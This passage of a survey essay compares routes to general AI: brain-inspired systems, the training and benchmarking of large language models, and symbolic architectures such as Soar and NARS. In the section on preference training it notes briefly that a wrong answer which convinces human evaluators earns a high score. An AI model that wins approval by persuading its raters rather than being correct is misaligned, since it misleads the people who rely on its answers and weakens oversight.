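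Experience replay is a clearer case of direct borrowing from theories of the brain. DeepMind's Atari-playing program stored some of its past experiences and trained on them again later. According to Hassabis and colleagues, the method came directly from the theory that the hippocampus records new events quickly while the neocortex learns from them more slowly.

### The search after 2017

A month before Hassabis and colleagues published their argument in July 2017, a Google team published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer calculates how relevant each piece of the text is to the piece it is working on, and mixes in information accordingly. Its designers called this operation attention, but Zador and colleagues describe the connection with attention in the brain as loose. Later improvements came mostly from more data, more computing power and better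 engineering, and none required a discovery about the brain.

This is fairly strong evidence against the practical advice in the 2017 paper. Researchers made a lot of progress in the search for working designs without looking at the brain again. Other designs can also process language, including state space models, which use mathematics that engineers first developed for navigation in space, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Working designs may be more common than Hassabis and colleagues assumed, at least for language.

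A defender can reply that the transformer is still a network of artificial neurons, and that its makers often finish its training with reinforcement learning. On this view, engineers already had the right general approach from neuroscience and only had to develop it. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but it credits ideas from decades ago and does not show that new ideas from neuroscience would help as much.

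### One module for each region

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, uses the brain's division of labour as a guide. Its researchers begin with anatomical data on which brain regions send signals to which. They pick a task that a group of regions performs together, split it into smaller functions and assign one to each region. They reject any assignment that would need a connection the anatomy lacks. Programmers can then write a module for each region, usually with machine learning, and connect the modules in the same way as the regions.

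For example, Akira Taniguchi, Hiroshi Yamakawa and a colleague compared the hippocampus and its neighbours with the software that lets a robot map an unfamiliar place while keeping track of its own position. Both have to combine a sense of movement with what is in view. The researchers used the anatomy to decide which region should do which part of the calculation, and published the resulting design in 2022.

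The method lets separate teams work on separate brain regions, which is a practical advantage. Its weakness is that knowing the brain's connections rules out some functions but doesn't identify the right one, so two quite different designs could both fit the anatomy. The obvious way to choose between them is to build both and see which works better. Nobody has yet assembled modules for a whole brain, so the approach has no overall test score to compare with other programmes' scores.

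### Many copies of one column

Jeff Hawkins co-founded the company Numenta to work out the principles of the neocortex. He built on Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the neocortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, the cortical column. In Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory, each column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina, but it learns models of whole objects by tracking where the patch is on the object as the finger or eye moves.

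Numenta's successor, the Thousand Brains Project, has built a system called Monty on this theory. A sensor measures the features, position and orientation of one small patch of an object. A learning module, which stands in for a column, keeps a list of hypotheses about what the object is and where the sensor is on it. The sensor then moves, and the module gives more weight to the hypotheses that correctly predicted the new reading. If several sensors are sensing the same object, their modules can reach an answer faster by voting.

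Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on a standard set of household objects. After little training, it could name each object and work out its orientation, even when that orientation was new. Monty could also tell when an object looked the same from several angles. It learned new objects without overwriting old ones, whereas ordinary neural networks tend to forget earlier tasks when they train on later ones. Monty avoids this because it changes only the part of its stored model that matches the current observation.

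These are real advantages for a robot, but the developers ran the tests themselves, and recognising household objects is a small part of general intelligence. Monty also receives three-dimensional positions and orientations as its main input, so it is hard to compare fairly with a network that works from flat images. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) expects the same modules to handle objects "at any level of abstraction", but nobody has yet shown that Monty can do mathematics.

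The biology is also uncertain. In 2005 the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence on cortical columns and called the column "a structure without a function". If they are right, Monty could still be a good design, but its success would owe less to the brain than its makers think.

### Spikes and low-power chips

Researchers who build spiking networks borrow the way neurons communicate. They use units like the integrate-and-fire neuron, which send a signal only when they reach a threshold. Suppose each of 1,000 units connects to 1,000 others. An ordinary network does a million multiplications to pass on their outputs, even if most are close to zero. If only 2% of the units spike, a spiking network needs 20,000 additions. Graphics processors are bad at skipping the silent units, so engineers have designed "neuromorphic" chips that work only when a spike arrives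 and store connections next to the units that use them.

The motive for borrowing the brain's methods is to save energy. Training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, according to Zador and colleagues. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first thirty years, so the training took roughly 200 times as much. The gap is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI could copy the trained model to serve many people, while a brain serves only one person.

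Training is the main obstacle for spiking neural networks. Backpropagation works by calculating how a small change in a weight would change the output, but a small change usually makes no difference to whether a unit spikes. Researchers get round this by treating the threshold as gradual during training. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that neuromorphic chips were more energy-efficient than ordinary ones but far less useful, and that nobody had found a "killer application" for them.

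In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small graphics processor, using half the energy. That saving is useful, but the system is still far less efficient than a brain, and the largest language models have well over a thousand times as many parameters.

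### Flourish

The largest recent private investment in this route went to Flourish, an American company that raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos. SiliconANGLE names the founders as Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create Internet Explorer. Two of the investors have ties to the founders. Catalio Capital also lists its own venture partner Joshua Vogelstein, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, as a co-founder. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, the other investor.

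Flourish plans to map real neurons with electron microscopes in its own laboratory, with cortical columns as one focus. Its founders hope to find what they call the brain's "core algorithm" and use it in models that need little power and keep learning after release. They are not trying to run a copy of anyone's brain. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) puts the power target at 20 to 50 watts, and the company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

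Flourish compares the brain with a server-grade graphics card, which it says uses about 30 times as much energy to process information. If the brain uses 20 watts, the card uses about 600, so the target would be to cut that by a factor of 12 to 30. The reduction would be more impressive if the new model could also do the work of a large language model, which usually runs on several such cards. As Tech Times points out, nobody knows whether the brain has a single core algorithm, and by June 2026 the company had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions.

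In *Biological Processing Units*, an earlier paper co-written by Vogelstein, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) turned the connectome, or wiring map, of a fruit fly larva into a network with fixed internal connections. They tested it on classifying small photographs and on chess, tasks the larva's brain did not evolve to do. Enlarging the network in a way that followed the connectome's structure improved its results on the photographs.

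A separate group designed an image-recognition network, FlyVision, based on the fruit fly's visual system. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports that FlyVision classified handwritten digits with 99.34% accuracy using 80,608 parameters, compared with about 11.2 million in ResNet18, a standard convolutional network. But FlyVision needed more arithmetic than ResNet18 because it reuses its parameters many times.

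The comparison with ResNet18 also favors FlyVision, because ResNet18 is far larger than this task requires. LeCun's LeNet-5 reached about 99% on the same digits in 1998 with about 60,000 parameters. FlyVision has improved slightly on LeNet-5, whose design borrowed from the visual cortex of cats.

### The case for more NeuroAI

Zador and his 26 co-authors, who include LeCun, Hawkins and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want much more money for NeuroAI, their name for research that connects neuroscience and AI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one, for example by building a dam like a beaver or jumping through trees like a squirrel. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and work up. They also call for scientists trained in both fields, a shared computing platform and basic research on how neurons compute.

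They start with animals because abstract thought is recent in evolution and rests on much older abilities to perceive and move. They think that if AI could match a mouse at perceiving and moving, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* proposes a similar plan. It calls for a new institution with at least $1 billion at its launch, whose work would include recording whole brains and emulating their functions.

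Part of the case is now out of date. Shortly before the release of ChatGPT, Zador and colleagues noted that no AI system had passed the Turing test. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5, told to act like a person, picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The complaint about bodies is harder to dismiss, because conversation does not test whether a machine can fetch a chess set from a shelf and set up the pieces.

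The main objection to the proposal is that AI already uses the abstractions worth borrowing from the brain. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that much of machine learning now follows its own path and builds on decades-old findings about the brain, but they call this a missed opportunity. A sceptic could instead take this as a sign that the later findings were less useful, or at least that engineers found easier ways to make progress.

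Sutton gave the sceptics a more general argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers keep building their ideas about how people think into AI systems, which helps for a while, but that simpler methods able to use more computing power eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. His argument counts against designs that fix the structure of thought in advance, as a region-by-region design might. It counts much less against looking in the brain for a better learning rule, because a learning rule is the kind of general method he favours.

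More money would not settle whether borrowing from the brain helps unless researchers also ran the right controls. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* proposes changing one borrowed feature at a time, such as the sparse wiring or the feedback loops, while keeping the number of parameters and the amount of training the same. If a network with scrambled wiring did just as well as FlyVision, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing.

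## Training large networks on human data

The leading AI companies train transformers to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further on people's preferences and on tasks with answers that a computer can check. They have done this without waiting for neuroscience to provide a better design.

### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that really came next had probability p, the prediction has a loss of

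loss = −log₂ p

measured in bits. A token with probability 0.25 costs 2 bits. If more training raises that probability to 0.5, the cost falls to 1 bit. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would cost 16.6 bits every time.

Developers average the loss over a huge number of tokens and use backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the average falls. Suppose the network gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, an average of 1.75. Researchers often convert this average into perplexity, which here is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. This means the predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time, measured before any further training, and suggested it as a way to track progress. Perplexity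 is a narrow measure because a lower value doesn't show which tasks a model has become better at.

Almost any knowledge can help a network predict text. Knowing grammar helps with most sentences, and being able to multiply makes it much easier to predict the number after "17 × 24 =".

A transformer makes its predictions through a stack of layers, most of which include the step called attention. For each token, the layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the token is probably relevant. The layer then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of the values:

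shareⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σ exp(score)

output = Σ shareⱼ · valueⱼ

Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", and the next word should be "are" rather than "is". If "keys" scores 3, "cabinet" scores 2 and the other three words score 0, the shares are about 66%, 24% and 3% each. Most of the output comes from "keys", so later layers have the information that the verb should be plural. Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes a rule about verbs. Real transformers also scale the scores down, run many of these comparisons in parallel, and alternate them with ordinary layers of artificial neurons.

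### Preferences and checkable answers

A network with only this training continues text. It might follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer, since exam papers usually contain several questions.

To make it more useful, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train another network, a reward model, to give each answer a score r that fits these choices:

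P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The method requires many human judgments, and AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, calls the cost of employing thousands of evaluators a major bottleneck.

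Some tasks don't need a human judge, because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code to see whether it works. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method makes each correct attempt more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to 0.25. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way, with no human-written solutions to copy after the first stage, had improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult American school mathematics competition.

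### How far these systems imitate people

In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict text that people wrote. A network that did this perfectly would make the same mistakes as people, and as often, because a correct answer is a bad prediction where the writer was wrong. Networks can also copy the form of a text without getting its content right. Jérémie Sublime's *The AI Race* (2024) describes how ChatGPT invented scientific references that combined a real journal with realistic authors and a suitable title.

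Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of, rather than to predict what people write. The model no longer has to imitate typical web text, but it still depends on human judgment, so a wrong answer that convinces the evaluators will get a high score.

Checkable tasks loosen the connection much more, because a checking program accepts any correct solution, whether or not a person would have thought of it. OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem about networks of points and lines. If the proof is right, the model cannot have copied it from a person, although it may well have combined methods it learned from people.

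Reinforcement learning also depends on human text, because it can only reward solutions that the model already tries sometimes. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when given many attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. The models were fairly small, and longer training may do more.

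Wang classifies ChatGPT as a project that duplicates human behaviour. But a model rewarded for proofs and working code is closer to his capability category, which requires only that a system's solutions match those of humans.

### Comparison with the brain

If a language model simulated the brain, its parts should resemble the brain's at some level of detail. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a convenient example because the company published the model's size and the amount of text used to train it.

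| | Large language model | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Weighted sums with no timing | Cells that spike and respond to many chemicals |
| Connections | 175 billion weights in GPT-3 | Roughly 600 trillion synapses |
| Wiring | Engineers choose the layers, and signals for each token pass through them in one direction | Grows under the influence of genes and experience, with loops throughout |
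| Learning | Backpropagation, after which the weights normally stay fixed | Synapses change throughout life, probably using mostly local signals |
| Language data | 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 | Perhaps 100 million words by the age of ten |
| Recent text | Direct access to every token in its input | A working memory of a few items |
| Energy | Over 1,000 megawatt-hours to train GPT-3 | About 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years |

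GPT-3 has about 3,400 times fewer connections than a human brain and was trained on over 2,000 times as much language as a ten-year-old has heard. The language figure somewhat overstates the difference in data, because a child also learns from sight, touch and movement. Even so, the difference is so large that GPT-3 and a child are unlikely to learn language in the same way.

Language models and brains resemble each other at a higher level. AAAI notes that language models rebuild memories from scattered pieces of information instead of fetching them from a fixed store. Human memory seems to work similarly, and both sometimes produce confident memories of things that never happened. But this similarity is in how memory behaves, and engineers arrived at it without copying the brain's memory mechanisms.

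### Predicting brain recordings from a language model

The best evidence for a deeper similarity comes from brain scans. In 2024 Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, to record five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They gave the same sentences to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and fitted a formula that used the model's internal numbers to predict how strongly the brain's language areas responded. On sentences they had not used for fitting, the predictions correlated at 0.38 with the real responses. That accounts for about 14% of the variation, though brain scans are so noisy that no formula could come close to 100%.

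The team then used the formula to find new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses, and showed them to new people. The "strong" sentences raised the response by about 86% compared with ordinary sentences, and the "weak" ones cut it by about 98%. This is much more convincing than a correlation alone, because the predictions were tested on sentences chosen to be extreme and on people whose brain data hadn't been used to build the formula.

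GPT-2's ability to predict the brain's response to a sentence still does not show that it works like a brain. Tuckute and colleagues found that the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed the sentence was. A network trained to predict text has to represent both properties, and apparently so does the brain, but they could calculate them in completely different ways.

Some matches are also weaker than they look. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three sets of recordings often used for these comparisons. Many earlier analyses had shuffled the data, which split recordings made moments apart between the fitting and test sets. With this shuffling, a formula that used only closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. Without it, on one of the datasets, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual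 words accounted for most of what GPT-2 XL could predict. Sentence length, at least, cannot explain the results of Tuckute and colleagues, whose sentences all had six words.

In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested whether language models match the brain more closely as they improve, as they should if brain-like processing makes them intelligent. They followed models of eight sizes through training. The match with the brain's language areas rose early, along with the models' grasp of grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Those later abilities matter more for AGI than grammar does, and the models seem to have gained them without becoming more like the brain's language areas.

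### Results by late 2026

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into a series of simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of passive reasoning, whereas the third requires a system to adapt to a new environment while acting in it. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading AI models all scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

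The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that feeds a model its input and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. With another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9%. OpenAI had already found in July that two settings tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that compressed its history when that history grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

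The high scores suggest that the models could reason well enough to solve the games and had been failing partly because they lost track of what they had done. But the memory is in the notes, and the models' weights do not change as they play, so they don't gain a lasting skill the way a person would.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports newer results from December. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a special harness. In a separate competition for open-source systems that can run offline, the winner scored 72.56%. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in that year's contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting the system during the test, so a larger network was not the only cause.

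METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by timing people on tasks and estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure. The horizon had been doubling roughly every four months.

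A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, and the more recent growth harder to dismiss.

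The bigger problem is that METR could include only tasks that somebody can mark, and those are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some things but were weaker at work that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

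Ramez Naam similarly concludes, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that models can handle much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's benchmark. He compares METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time in real work also grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

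METR saw Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders cannot check much of this. METR also said the estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

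### The AAAI survey

Many AI researchers have doubted that this route can reach AGI. In a survey of 475 people for AAAI's March 2025 report, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research.

The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is slightly misleading, because the question covered all current approaches. It also asked about scaling them up, so someone could answer "unlikely" while expecting AGI to come from a language model with one or two important additions.

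The 76% may also represent fewer people than it seems to, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with bodies. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in the same range, there were about 110 to 200 sceptics. *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025), a chapter on hype in the same report, warns that its respondents selected themselves. Of the 36% who answered its questions, 79% thought public perception of AI did not match reality, but people who already disliked the hype were probably more likely to choose that topic.

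Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder, the report also identifies gaps in current systems' long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and understanding of cause and effect, among others. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have separate objections to learning mainly from human text.

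Later results have weakened the argument that these models cannot plan. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game and completes all its levels has to plan, and the growth in METR's time horizons is hard to explain if models still cannot manage long tasks. The argument that they lack continual learning is much stronger, since saving notes is a limited substitute for learning. A new employee who had perfect notes but could not improve with practice would still be at a disadvantage.

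The main prediction is harder to judge, because companies did not only scale up the systems they had in early 2025. They also added much more reinforcement learning and better ways of managing memory. Both ideas already existed in some form when AAAI ran its survey, and neither required a new theory of intelligence. A sceptic can say that these additions prove scale was not enough, but they do little to support the claim that AGI needs a different approach.

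### Sublime's argument against neural networks

Sublime makes the more fundamental objection that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, however large they become. People sometimes cite his article as a 2025 AAAI conference paper, but the conference only reprinted its abstract. He submitted the article in August 2023, before companies began training language models heavily on checkable tasks.

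He argues first that a network's inputs and outputs are fixed and that changing them means training it again from scratch, so a network trained to read text cannot start accepting images. This was already too strong. In 2022 DeepMind's Flamingo connected a trained language model to an image-processing system by training new layers between them, without changing the language model's weights. Fixed outputs are also less of a restriction when the output is text, because the model can write programs or instructions for other software.

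Sublime also says that learning requires a differentiable objective, meaning that a small change in the network produces a small, measurable change in the score. That would rule out pass-or-fail tests, but reinforcement learning can use them because it adjusts the probability of each attempt, which is differentiable even if the reward is not. This is how a reward of 0 or 1 could improve DeepSeek's model. Sublime adds that such training leaves no place for hard rules. That is a fair description of what happens inside the network, but a model can still write rules as code and have an ordinary computer apply them exactly.

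His most ambitious argument is that, for a fixed design and a fixed range of problems, repeated training must eventually stop helping. He imagines a quantity L that measures how far a system can go beyond its training examples. L is positive if the system can solve new kinds of problem and zero if it can only repeat what it has seen. He claims that L approaches zero as the number of examples grows.

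He states this property without deriving it, and his conclusion would not follow from it anyway. If the examples eventually covered every kind of problem, L would be zero because no new problems would remain, and the system would be fully general. The argument also assumes that the design stays fixed, but companies regularly train larger networks with changed designs. Starting again is expensive, as Sublime says, but these companies can afford it.

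His argument is stronger for objectives that nobody can write down. One reason he expects trouble with complex tasks is that developers may have no way to score an answer when even they do not know the best one. Programs that check answers have mostly solved this problem for mathematics and programming. Nobody has an equivalent for choosing a research direction or designing a useful experiment, and METR's staff found the models' attempts to design evaluations useless.

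## Symbols, programs and formal theories of intelligence

Many researchers in AAAI's survey expected human-level reasoning to need symbolic techniques, and some projects have worked on that assumption since the 1980s. Their designers decide how a mind should store knowledge and choose actions, then program that design. Other researchers start from a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, or have a computer search for short programs that account for the data it has received.

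### One decision in Soar

A cognitive architecture is the part of an artificial mind that stays the same from task to task: its memories, its way of making decisions and its ways of learning. Programmers then add knowledge about particular tasks. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar, one of the two oldest and most widely used architectures, which Laird has worked on for 40 years. Soar does not model neurons because its developers think they can capture what the human mind does without that level of detail.

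Soar stores skills as if-then rules. Some rules propose actions, called operators, while others compare the proposals or carry out the chosen one. All rules whose conditions hold fire in parallel, but Soar selects only one operator at a time.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NL2GenSym*, illustrate this with a puzzle in which someone has a tap, a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, and needs exactly 1 litre. With both jugs empty, one decision cycle could go like this:

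1. **Input.** Working memory, which holds the current situation, receives the facts that both jugs are empty and the goal is 1 litre.
2. **Propose.** Rules suggest filling the 5-litre jug and filling the 3-litre jug. Other rules may add preferences, for example that one of these is better.
3. **Select.** A fixed procedure compares the preferences and picks an operator, say filling the 3-litre jug.
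4. **Apply.** Another rule changes the contents of that jug in working memory from 0 to 3 litres.
5. **Output.** Soar sends any resulting command to the outside world, perhaps to a robot arm, and the next cycle begins.

If the rules rate several operators as equally good, Soar picks one at random. The Soar manual has an example with three blocks and six possible first moves.

But if no rule specifies which jug to fill first, Soar reaches an impasse. It creates a substate, a temporary workspace with its own decision cycle, where it can test each option without moving any water. If it fills the 3-litre jug first, it can pour that into the 5-litre jug, refill the 3-litre jug and pour again until the 5-litre jug is full, which leaves 1 litre after four moves. Starting with the 5-litre jug takes at least six. The substate therefore produces a preference for the 3-litre jug, which ends the impasse,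 and Soar discards the substate.

Soar also learns from the impasse, through a process called chunking. It traces which facts about the original situation its conclusion depended on, and makes them the conditions of a new rule: if the jugs hold 5 and 3 litres, both are empty and the goal is 1 litre, prefer to fill the 3-litre jug. The rule leaves out facts the reasoning didn't use, such as the jugs' colour. The next time Soar meets this situation, it chooses immediately. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes this as the most remarkable way Soar learns, because a program that writes its own rules is in effect updating its source code.

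Chunking works only when the reasoning in the substate would come out the same way every time, so Soar doesn't use it for decisions that relied on numerical estimates of reward. Soar adjusts those estimates by reinforcement learning instead.

Soar can also reach an impasse because no rule proposes an operator, or because no rule specifies how to carry out the operator it has chosen. The second kind of impasse is useful for large tasks. For example, a robot can select "fetch the object" as a single operator and then work out the smaller steps in a substate.

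### What Soar's agents have done

The largest Soar program, TacAir-Soar, has more than 8,000 rules. In the 1990s it flew simulated American military aircraft in training exercises, changing missions as circumstances required and talking to other pilots in standard military language. Another program, Rosie, has learned errands for a mobile robot and over 60 games and puzzles from a human teacher's instructions, often learning a game or puzzle in a single session. Researchers have run Soar on more than 20 kinds of real robot.

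Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that he thinks a humanlike agent needs. He gave it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five, and "no" on two: a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He cautioned against trusting these ratings too much, because an ability demonstrated on a few tasks may not extend to all the others. He thinks Soar most lacks the ability to start with some basic knowledge and become capable by itself. Without close human guidance, the Soar agent Rosie "is unable to get very far on its own".

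A language model might supply some of the missing common sense. *CogRec* (2025) describes a product recommender that queries a language model whenever Soar reaches an impasse, then uses chunking to turn the answer into a permanent rule. The danger is that a bad answer would also become a permanent rule.

Yuan and colleagues use a language model to avoid writing Soar's rules by hand, which takes so much time and expertise that few people use the architecture. The model writes rules from a description in ordinary language, Soar runs them, and the model reads a record of the run and suggests corrections. This produced working rules for water-jug puzzles more than 86% of the time. The best rules needed about twice as many decision cycles as the perfect solution and about a thousandth as many as the baseline methods. The test was fairly easy, though. They tested only one type of puzzle, and the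 language model could consult Soar's official example programs, which include solutions to it.

Soar is still in use. Its homepage offers version 9.6.3 and advertised a workshop in May 2025, and its *Publications* page lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on drones, factory assistants and cars that change lanes. Most of these applications are specialised, and none comes close to general intelligence.

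### What language agents still lack

Supporters of cognitive architectures can argue that AI companies are slowly rebuilding them. A language agent is a language model surrounded by software that gives it memory, tools and a way to pursue goals over many steps. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten older architectures with eight general-purpose agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems. Modern agents already had much of what the older designs specified, including memory that improves with use, recovery from failure and the learning of reusable skills. The agents' developers had often arrived at these mechanisms independently.

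Fan and Lan identify five combinations that no system they reviewed had fully implemented. One is how Soar handles an impasse. The program recognises a particular kind of failure, resolves it in a separate workspace and turns the solution into a rule. An agent that saves a note after solving a problem does only part of this, because it still has to find the note, read it and decide to follow it.

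This is a good reason to study Soar but a weaker reason to build AGI with it. Fan and Lan recommend adding the missing mechanisms to language agents rather than reconstructing an old architecture. They don't claim that the additions would improve performance, and nobody had independently checked their coding of the systems. They also removed a sixth gap from their list after finding a recent system that had already filled it, which suggests that developers may fill the others without returning to Soar.

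### NARS and OpenCog Hyperon

NARS and OpenCog Hyperon also aim at general intelligence, but their designers disagree about how many mechanisms it needs. In a classification by strategy, Wang calls NARS "unified" because it extends a single technique step by step, and OpenCog "integrated" because its designers first plan an architecture and then fill it with modules that use different techniques.

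The single technique in NARS is a logic for reasoning with too little knowledge and too little time, which Wang regards as the normal condition of any mind. NARS therefore never treats what it has learned from experience as certain. Each statement carries two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + 1)

Here w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part of it that supports the statement. If NARS has data on ten birds and nine of them flew, "birds fly" has a frequency of 9/10, or 0.9, and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. If five of the next ten fly, the frequency falls to 14/20, or 0.7, but the confidence rises to 20/21, or 0.95, because the system now has more evidence.

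Confidence falls when NARS draws a conclusion from two uncertain statements. From "robins are birds" (frequency 1, confidence 0.9) and the original "birds fly" (frequency 0.9, confidence 0.91), it concludes that robins fly, with frequency 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and confidence 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.74. Wang thinks that the same logic can also account for learning and planning, using a richer language at each stage of development.

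The demonstrations so far are small. In 2020 Patrick Hammer and colleagues connected NARS to software that tracks objects in street video. The system inferred which areas were for cars and which were for pedestrians from the movement of vehicles and people, and could then flag unusual behaviour. In 2023 Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared one version of NARS with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, on simple simulated tasks. NARS was competitive, particularly when the same action could have different results. Research on NARS continues, but nobody has shown that it can handle anything like the range of tasks that a language model can.

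Hyperon is a rewrite of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Ben Goertzel helped found. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that draws on human cognitive science without trying to copy the mind or brain in detail. Its central store, the Atomspace, is a network in which a link can connect other links as well as individual items. It can therefore represent a statement about another statement, such as "Ben doubts that Anna owns a dog". Logical reasoning, neural networks and other methods can all read from and write to this store.

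Hyperon also has its own programming language, MeTTa. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) explains that MeTTa programs are stored in the Atomspace and act on it. In principle, Hyperon could therefore examine and rewrite its own programs as easily as the facts it stores.

The earlier version of OpenCog controlled simple characters in virtual worlds, and its developers experimented with using it to control a small humanoid robot. Hyperon has fewer demonstrated results. The 2023 paper mostly describes its design and plans, and the developers released an early test version in 2024.

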